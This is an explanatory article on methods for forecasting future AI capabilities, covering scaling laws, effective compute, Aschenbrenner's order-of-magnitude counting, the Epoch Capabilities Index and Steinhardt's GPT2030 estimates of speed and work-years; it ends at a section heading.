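# Forecasting the Capabilities of Future AI Models with Scenarios and Thought Experiments

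## What a thought experiment about a future AI model is

Suppose a company trains a language model with 100 times as much computation as today's largest models. What could that model do, and how could anyone know before the company built it?

In a thought experiment about a future AI model, a forecaster starts with an assumption like this one and works out what follows from it. The forecaster describes a hypothetical model, one that does not exist yet, through stated assumptions about its training, size or speed. A well-known example is GPT2030, the language model that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt imagined for the year 2030 in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023). The method borrows from trend forecasting and philosophy, and knowing a little about both, and about how developers train these models, helps in judging any particular result.

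### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a function that predicts text well, which turns out to require knowledge of grammar and facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then train the model further on examples of useful answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

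Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP by Steinhardt's figures. A model with 100 times as much training compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more, would take about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to what went into its training. In its simplest form it reads

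L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. The error falls smoothly as compute grows, but slowly. Take b = 0.05 for illustration: 100 times the compute multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. A hundredfold increase in compute buys a reduction of about a fifth, and the next fifth requires another hundredfold increase. Since the curve is smooth, a developer can fit it to cheap training runs and read off the likely error of an expensive one before paying for it.

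Researchers can also use scaling laws to estimate a larger model's size and how much text it would train on. Under the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute. The hypothetical model with 100 times the compute would then have about ten times as many parameters and train on about ten times as much text.

The first part of the opening question therefore has a fairly exact answer if it is about predicting tokens, but hardly anyone asks it for that reason. A planner wants to know whether the model could find a flaw in a bank's software or run a laboratory for a week, and the curve doesn't predict either.

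### Extrapolation, forecast, scenario and thought experiment

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and much confusion comes from taking one of them for another.

Extrapolating a trend means extending it beyond the data measured so far. *AI in 2030*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, extrapolates scores on existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. If those trends simply continue, several benchmarks would be solved by 2030, including tests of writing complex scientific software from a plain description and of answering open-ended questions about biology protocols. An extrapolation covers only the quantity being measured, and it assumes that whatever has driven the trend so far will continue to do so.

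A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range, that people can later check. Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that in 2030 there would be a general-purpose model able to assemble a scale-replica Ferrari without human help, under rules from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Anyone can check that claim once 2030 is over. A forecast that holds only on some assumption ("if the company gets the chips, then...") is a conditional forecast, and people can check it only if the assumption comes true.

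A scenario describes a course of events. For example, a company might finish a model in spring, use it to speed up its own research, and find by autumn that a rival has stolen the model's parameters. The events must follow from the stated assumptions, but the writer doesn't have to say how likely they are. A scenario whose events don't happen is therefore a failed forecast only if the writer also gave it a probability.

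In a thought experiment, a person makes an assumption and works out what follows from it. The result always has the form "if this, then that", and the person does not have to believe the "if". One piece of work often combines a thought experiment with an extrapolation, a scenario and a forecast. A forecaster extrapolates compute to get the assumption, reasons from it to the model's abilities, writes a scenario around them, and finally attaches a probability to a date. The forecaster can easily introduce an ability as a supposition and later present that ability as a finding.

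Steinhardt also distinguishes between zeroth-order and first-order forecasting. In zeroth-order forecasting, a person looks at the best current model and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable. In first-order forecasting, the person measures how fast things have been changing, projects that rate forward, and then considers why it might slow down or speed up. The names resemble terms in calculus, where a zeroth-order approximation uses only the value of a curve at a point and a first-order approximation also uses its slope.

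One of his examples shows the difference. In 2022, Google's Minerva model solved 50% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH test, where scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year. Someone going by feel might guess 60% for the following year, while projecting the same rate gives 80% or more. But that rate would push the score past 100% in the second year, so the projection is only useful with the second half of the definition, which covers slowdowns.

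Steinhardt thinks that zeroth-order forecasts usually come out too low in a field that moves quickly. He does grant them something in a footnote: many of the people whom ChatGPT astonished would already have been impressed by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with a less friendly interface, had they looked at it. A good knowledge of the present is worth a lot. (The term has a second use. For CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, zeroth-order forecasting means averaging three to five comparable historical cases to get a baseline, which is a more careful procedure than going by feel.)

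### What evidence a thought experiment can give

First-order forecasting needs a trend, and a task that no model can do at all has none, because every score so far is zero. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, centres his argument on this point in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He thinks extrapolation is the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks where models already have some minimal competence. For other tasks, he recommends reasoning from first principles about how hard each one is.

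Erdil's case rests largely on examples of failed extrapolation. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, deep learning had made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation. The other method has a shorter track record. Erdil's most famous example of it is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date still in the future. Kurzweil based the prediction on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the growth of computer hardware.

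Erdil also offers his own calculation, which is a good example of this kind of thought experiment. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a network to human level, given the right learning algorithm. Developers passed that amount of compute around 2023, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution found one, and thermodynamic limits imply that its search took less than 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between what humanity has used so far (up to about 10^30) and 10^45. If cumulative compute use grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it covers three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halves this in case the model is wrong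 and gets 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He believes the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

Nothing in this calculation is a new observation, and still a number comes out at the end. Where did the information come from?

Philosophers have long argued over what a thought experiment is, mostly using examples from physics. Their standard example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) retells. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If a musket ball is tied to a cannon ball, the pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone, so it must fall faster. But the slower musket ball must also hold the cannon ball back, so the pair must fall more slowly. Galileo resolved this contradiction by concluding that all bodies fall at the same speed,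 which he apparently learned without a physical experiment.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details. Whatever we learn from it about the world was already in its premises, stated or tacit, and the reasoning only transforms it. Details such as the cannon ball and the tower may help the reader follow the argument, but it would be just as strong without them, because its strength depends only on its premises and logic.

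James Robert Brown, Norton's long-standing opponent, thinks a few special thought experiments go further. He says Galileo had no new data and did not derive his conclusion from old data either, so Galileo must have grasped a law of nature by a kind of intellectual perception. Brown compares this to how Platonists think mathematicians grasp truths about numbers. He accepts that this perception can be mistaken.

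Brown's critics complain that he gives no rule for telling good intuitions from bad ones, and Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, adds that the theory covers only a very small class of thought experiments, which leaves the general puzzle unsolved. Against Norton, some philosophers reply that one can also restate any real experiment as an argument, and nobody concludes from this that real experiments are dispensable. They also ask where the premises come from, since we may find them by imagining the case. Michael Stuart argues in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never really justifies a thought experiment. Many philosophers take a position between Brown's and Norton's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular account at present is that people build a mental model of the situation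 and run it, much as an engineer runs a simulation.

The dispute is easier to settle for forecasts about AI than for physics. Brown claims direct insight only for a handful of cases about laws of nature. What a company's next model can do depends on data, engineering and money, so nobody can perceive it by intellect alone. Norton's test is therefore the one to apply, which means looking for the premise that the conclusion most depends on. In Erdil's calculation, this is the even spread over orders of magnitude up to 10^45. If the upper limit is 10^35 instead, on the ground that engineers search more cleverly than blind mutation, the same arithmetic gives 60% rather than 20%. Neither limit comes from a measurement of how hard the algorithm is to find.

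Unstated premises are more harmful because nobody thinks to vary them. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. He argued that either the spear flies on or something beyond the edge stops it, so space has no edge and must be infinite. His argument assumed that a space without an edge must be infinite. Mathematicians later described spaces that are finite and have no edge, as a circle is finite and has no end, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

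One remedy is to retell the story with a detail changed. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. He argued that she learns something new when she first sees a red tomato, so the physical facts are not all the facts. Daniel Dennett showed his Mary a bright blue banana, and she immediately said it was a trick because she already knew enough to tell. His version does not refute Jackson's, but it makes readers less sure what Mary would do. Kathleen Wilkes complained that stories about people who split like amoebas often leave out the background conditions. "A model with 100 times the compute" has the same problem until someone specifies what data it trained on, what tools it has and how long it may run.

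### Steinhardt's third anchor

A thought experiment about AI can supply hypotheses that nobody would have reached from the facts at hand, even if it cannot supply new facts. Steinhardt (2022) proposes roughly this role for it in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*. He uses "anchor" to mean a class of things broadly similar to future AI systems, from which one can draw predictions. Most people in machine learning use current systems as their anchor. He says this is a good place to start but misses abilities that appear only in larger models. Others use humans, and ask what people do well that current systems do badly. He objects that such comparisons are very persuasive despite having a mixed record at best.

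Forecasters using the third anchor treat the system as a perfect optimiser and ask what it would do. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt regards it as one case among many, since each new "what if" gives another point of comparison.

Steinhardt gives an example that is closer to engineering. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Steinhardt expects most of a model's learning to eventually happen this way, as assistants run for longer and get better at it. The methods that developers use to shape a model during training would then influence its behaviour less, and the tendencies it already had would influence it more. The change could also come suddenly, because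 in-context learning is faster than training. Each step is open to challenge, as Steinhardt intends. He calls for thought experiments that state their assumptions clearly, set out the consequences in detail and, ideally, connect to present-day research.

He acknowledges that thought experiments do badly on details. Early ones imagined a single AI far ahead of every other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. The perfect optimiser also leaves out most of what researchers know about real neural networks, such as that they train smoothly and that their inner workings can be inspected. Elsewhere in the same series, *More Is Different for AI*, he argues that we can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones, and calls this his biggest disagreement with the philosophical camp.

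Steinhardt then gave each anchor a rough weight based on how much he relies on it. The shares in the last column are each weight divided by the total, 10.7.

| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
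| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Steinhardt gives thought experiments about a fifth of the total weight, half as much as current machine learning and more than six times as much as humans, which he ranks low partly because they are a single example. He thinks most people neglect "complex systems", a category that includes brains, organisations and ecosystems. He would also accept giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but he finds a five-to-one ratio in either direction indefensible and believes many people hold one without saying so.

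These weights record one researcher's judgement and are not probabilities. One reader objected that they mean little without a specific question, since a future system may resemble humans in some respects and not in others, and Steinhardt says that the right weights depend on the question. If a hypothesis comes from one of his top three anchors and he cannot strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he does give it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. That is enough to justify investigating the hypothesis, but far from enough to justify believing it.

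To go beyond a hypothesis, a forecaster first measures how much models have improved from one generation to the next, since "100 times the compute" means little without knowing how much earlier increases of that size improved models. The forecaster can then use stated assumptions to derive a future model's properties, such as its speed and the number of copies its owner could run, and try to predict its scores on particular tasks. Some abilities will be hard to predict because smaller models show no sign of them, so the forecaster has to assume they will emerge and reason from there. It makes sense to write out one future step by step, and to compare and rank it against others, only after this work is done. Once the forecast dates arrive, someone can check the predictions against what happened.

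## Measuring the step from one model generation to the next

Many forecasters extrapolate from the last two AI models to the next one. They reason that GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3, so the next model should exceed GPT-4 by about as much. This argument compares model generations, which are groups of models that differ from the previous group by a large step in training inputs or measured ability, regardless of product names.

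To make the argument properly, a forecaster has to measure how much more went into the newer model than into the older one, and how much more the newer model could do. The argument holds only if the next model receives an increase in inputs of the same size and that increase produces the same gain in ability. Ability is much harder to measure than inputs, for which forecasters have a workable unit, although they disagree about how fast one part of it grows.

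### Effective compute

A developer can improve a model by spending more operations on its training, or by getting more out of each operation through better algorithms and data. Effective compute combines the two. If C is the training compute and A is the algorithmic gain since some base year, then

E = C × A

A gain of 10 means that a developer can now reach with a tenth of the compute what took the full amount in the base year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then counts as 10^26. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

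log E = log C + log A

so a forecaster can simply add up the orders of magnitude from each source.

Suppose training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2 times) and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (0.48 orders of magnitude). Over four years, compute contributes 2 orders of magnitude and algorithms 1.9. Effective compute therefore grows by 3.9 orders of magnitude, or about 8,100 times.

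The figure for algorithmic progress is the least certain. The usual estimate, a factor of 3 a year, comes from a 2024 study of the years 2012 to 2023, which Anson Ho summarises in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses newer models and gives a factor of 6 a year by its main method and 20 by another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the same data. Ho, who worked on two of these estimates, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

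The table repeats the four-year example with these rates and leaves the growth of training compute as it was.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Source | Orders of magnitude in four years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 3.2 | 1,600 times |
| 3 times | Ho | 3.9 | 8,100 times |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, main method | 5.1 | 130,000 times |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 6.0 | 1 million times |
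| 16 times | MIRI, median | 6.8 | 6.6 million times |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 8.8 | 625 million times |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted mean | 9.1 | 1.3 billion times |

The last result is about 800,000 times the first, and only one input has changed.

The estimates differ so much partly because the data are thin. A common method is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. When there are few models, a single pair can produce an implausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold each month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho discards such cases but admits they lower his trust in the method. The statistical models can instead be sensitive to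 their assumptions. In one of his own, Ho assumed that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

These rates may not apply to the next leading model. Most of them measure how quickly other developers catch up with an ability that some model already has, and those developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy. Distillation therefore raises the measured A without helping anyone reach a new level of ability, so the highest figures in the table probably overstate what the next leading model will gain.

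Another problem with adding the two logarithms is that A may depend on C. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimated gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023 and tried to reproduce it by removing key innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature for less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest appeared only as they increased the compute. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

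If that pattern holds at full size, a good part of "algorithmic progress" has come from building bigger models, and a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also lower the expected rate of algorithmic progress. Ho takes the result seriously but warns that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated across another five orders of magnitude. He also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

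### Aschenbrenner's count

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of this kind, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). Training compute had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, and he estimated that better algorithms added about another 0.5 a year. He then compared the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it.

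| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Practical limits removed | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The figures are orders of magnitude, so his best guess of 5 means 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. He concluded that the world should expect another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

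His yearly rates add up to 4 orders of magnitude over four years, though, which is 10,000 times. Dates explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027. The other way to reach 5 is to assume the larger increase in compute, from a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. He called that increase plausible and the smaller one very likely. The low end of his range, 3 orders of magnitude, matters more for the conclusion. It is an increase of 1,000 times, whereas the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was at least 30,000 times by his figures. A second jump of equal size is therefore his central case, but a good part of his range falls short of it.

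The last row of the table, "unhobbling", has no numbers because Aschenbrenner left it out of the sum. Unhobbling means removing practical limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it write out its reasoning, browse the web, run code or read much longer documents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of multi-step tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better further training and tools nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner judged the gains from unhobbling to be roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms, but saw no clean way to put them on the same scale. Leaving them out of the sum was sensible, but it means that a large part of his forecast is not quantified.

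He illustrated the jump by comparing models to schoolchildren. GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, because it could string together a few plausible sentences. GPT-3 was an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 was a smart high-schooler who passes exams and writes code. He wrote that another step of the same size would probably lead to models that outperform people with PhDs. In his view, that step and the removal of practical limits made it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which he thought would start to speed up AI research itself.

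Aschenbrenner calls the comparison between models and school years flawed and highly imperfect, yet most of the inference depends on it. His arithmetic gives "about 100,000 times the effective compute". The scaling laws predict that this increase will lower the error in predicting the next token, and he cites evidence that scores on some coding problems also improve smoothly with compute. None of this shows which school year a model's abilities correspond to.

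The ladder of school ages leads readers to expect that the next models will reach the level of a university student and then a doctorate, without evidence that more compute will get them there. It also implies that a model's abilities develop together, as a person's tend to. A teenager who passes a physics exam can also remember last week and keep working on a project for several days, but Aschenbrenner himself lists long-term memory and long projects among the things GPT-4 could not do. He also chose the ages after seeing what each model did, by asking at what age a child's work would have been equally impressive. Three ages chosen this way will form a rising line whether or not later models continue it.

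He acknowledged several ways the forecast could fail, and discussed a shortage of data the most. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, has about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating text in training helps at first, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. He expected the laboratories to find a way around this, but admitted that progress might stall if they did not.

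He also thinks the fast rates are temporary. Spending on a single training run can rise from a million dollars to hundreds of billions only once, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy. He therefore spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of calendar years, and thinks this decade is unusually likely to produce human-level AI. If it doesn't, he expects slower progress and a long wait.

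### GPT-5 and the missing hundredfold step

Until 2025, forecasters could use OpenAI's version numbers as a rough unit of measurement, because each whole-number step had come with about 100 times more training compute. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its first stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published either figure.

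Their explanation starts from the two stages of training, which are pre-training on text and post-training on useful answers and problems. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found that they could get much more out of post-training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now needs only $20 million of pre-training.

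OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more problems to train on and more time. Anthropic was already ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for something called GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute, by Epoch AI's figures, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Had training compute grown by half an order of magnitude a year, these models would have used about 18 times as much as GPT-4. The largest training runs kept growing quickly, but they often didn't produce the best models. Estimating ability from training compute alone would have missed most of the progress in those years.

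Aschenbrenner had foreseen part of this. Three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, he wrote that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thought, equivalent to a few minutes' work, and that a model able to use millions could work for months. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex had shown that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute at run time could replace one order of magnitude in training. From this he guessed that 4 orders of magnitude more run-time compute might improve a model as much as 3 orders of magnitude more training compute, though nobody knew whether the ratio for a board game would hold for language.

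Longer reasoning makes effective compute harder to use as a unit, because C excludes the compute a model uses to answer. The same trained model can perform at several levels depending on how long it reasons. C itself has also become hard to define. For example, a developer may train a small model on practice problems written by a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's compute, but does not settle the question.

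The name "GPT-5" also covers more than one model. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as more of a product release, a family of models with a router that picks one for each request. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at "GPT-5", in which case OpenAI moved the name from one model to another. Epoch also expected compute to return to its earlier growth with GPT-6, because post-training could not keep growing so quickly for much more than a year before it used the whole budget.

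### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since the inputs no longer identify a generation, a forecaster can try to measure ability directly. A single benchmark is no use over several years, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which assigns each model an ability K and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

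score = σ(s × (K − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above it 88%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all known scores at once, so two models can be compared without ever having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It contained no information about dates or training compute, which makes it a useful check on forecasts that start from compute.

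The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts the original GPT-4 at 126.2. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, at 166.

| Step | Gain in points | Time between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 2.4 years | 9.9 |
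| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 1.07 years | 14.9 |

Did GPT-6 Astra exceed GPT-5 as GPT-5 exceeded GPT-4? Counted from one product name to the next, it gained only two-thirds as much. Counted by the year, progress was half as fast again. Neither result is exact. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier step was somewhere between 20 and 29 points. Models close to Astra have intervals of about 3 points either way, which would put the later step between 13 and 19. (Another Epoch AI page gives Astra 167.)

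Version numbers don't reliably show how much models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scores 162. That is 12 points above GPT-5 and 4 below GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5 and has practically the same score.

The earlier step was just as uneven. When Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release, the best model scored about 4 points above GPT-4. A forecaster using the index then would have projected a score of about 133 for August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 150. Reasoning models explain the gap. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that two separate lines, one for each kind of model, fit the history best, with a single jump between them and a slope two to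 three times steeper afterwards. A forecaster may project the steeper slope, but projecting another jump means assuming another new training method like the one that caused the first.

A point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, much as with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay adds that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, and treats the 2024 acceleration as a case where that matters. The objection weakens any claim that one step was exactly two-thirds the size of another, but it has less effect on the ranking of models, which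 Ho and colleagues found to match what users report.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI scores mathematics and software engineering separately, and GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The ranking can depend on which composite index is used. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the ECI, but the two are level on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines a different set of tests. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which raises the index more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI's scores shift whenever it adds results, and in November 2026 it changed the underlying statistical model, so later tables may not match these figures.

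Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a step on the scale gives little information about performance on particular tasks. They suggest the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a natural unit, since many people have used both, but they can't say what a model two such jumps ahead could do. They instead translate the scale into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The two measures are closely correlated, and when the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. They extended both trends and forecast a time horizon of 17 working weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

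Epoch AI has since tried a more direct test. In November 2026, it gave real tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two then at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

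## Deriving a future model's properties from stated assumptions

From assumptions about a model's training, a forecaster can estimate how quickly the model works and how many copies of it a company could run, neither of which a capability index score measures. Jacob Steinhardt did this for GPT2030 in *What will GPT-2030 look like*, published on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

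He defined GPT2030 as a system with the abilities, computing resources and speed projected for large language models in 2030. The table lists his main forecasts. He estimated that each range has a 50% chance of containing the true value.

| Property of GPT2030 | Central forecast | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with human thinking | 5 times | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Speed if the owner pays 5 times more per operation | 125 times | None given |
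| Work it could do with the compute that trained it | 1.8 million years | 0.4 to 10 million years |
| Learning by all its copies together | 2,500 years per day | None given |
| Work without supervision | Several days | None given |
| Mathematics | Better than most professionals at proving well-posed theorems | None given |
| Programming and hacking | Superhuman | None given |

He also expected developers to train the model on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures, network traffic and astronomical images, and thought it might understand stars and genes better than people do. He was much less confident about its physical skills.

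Steinhardt has stronger support for some of these forecasts than for others. He calculated the years of work from published figures, but he admits that the several days without supervision are a guess.

### From training compute to years of work

A company that has trained a large model still owns or rents the chips it used. Steinhardt therefore asks how much work the finished model could do with the amount of computation used to train it. He starts with GPT-3, whose figures are known.

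Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Steinhardt converts tokens into human work using a published estimate that people think at 380 words a minute. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute.

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ 3.5 × 10^11 ≈ 9 × 10^11 tokens

9 × 10^11 ÷ 500 ≈ 1.8 × 10^9 minutes ≈ 3,400 years

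These are years of continuous thinking, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 15,000 years to do as much.

Getting from GPT-3 to 2030 takes four more steps.

1. **Training compute.** One projection, based on more than 500 earlier models, gave 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP for 2030, and forecasters on Metaculus expected about 2.3 × 10^27. Steinhardt took the geometric mean, 10^28, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.
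2. **The square-root rule.** By the Chinchilla law, a model with 33,000 times the compute should be only about 180 times larger (the square root of 33,000), and each token costs 180 times more to produce. The budget still buys 33,000 ÷ 180, or about 180 times as many tokens. This raises 3,400 years to 620,000.
3. **GPT-3's inefficient size.** GPT-3 was about four times larger than it should have been for its training compute. A model of the right size would have produced four times as many tokens for the same money, which brings the total to 2.5 million years.
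4. **The data correction.** The square-root rule also requires 180 times as much training text. If good text ran out, Steinhardt thought the increase might be only 8-fold. If developers had models write new training text, the extra computation could raise the factor to 300. He settled on 100, with a range from 12 to 200.

The answer should then be 3,400 × 4 × 100, or 1.36 million years, but Steinhardt reports 1.8 million. The difference is a factor of 1.32, very close to the 4/3 he uses to turn words into tokens. Using 380 tokens a minute instead of 500 gives 4,500 years for GPT-3, and 4,500 × 4 × 100 is 1.8 million. He may have left out the conversion at this step, or he might just as well have used a growth factor of about 130 and rounded it in the text. The discrepancy is small compared with a range whose upper end is 25 times its lower end.

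The calculation also assumes that developers will find, generate or usefully repeat about 160 trillion tokens of training text, roughly five times what Common Crawl holds after simple deduplication. Training on one token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, whatever the size of the model, so the compute that trained a model can always produce about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. By this ratio, 1.8 million years of work implies about 160 trillion training tokens, compared with the 300 billion implied by GPT-3's figures.

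Steinhardt adds that GPT2030 could finish all this work in 2.4 months, because a year's work takes a fifth of a year at 5 times human speed. This doesn't follow unless the company gets more chips. He assumes elsewhere that training lasts at most 1.2 years, so the same chips would also need 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work. They could run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed, and either way they would do 300,000 years of work in 2.4 months. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. Steinhardt does think that a company with a strong reason might run ten times as many copies, so his figure is possible with that further assumption.

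The learning forecast uses the same estimate. Copies of a model have identical parameters, so a developer can average the changes each copy learns and apply the result to every copy. If a million copies each learn for a day at human speed, together they gain a million days of experience, about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500.

### Trading cost for speed

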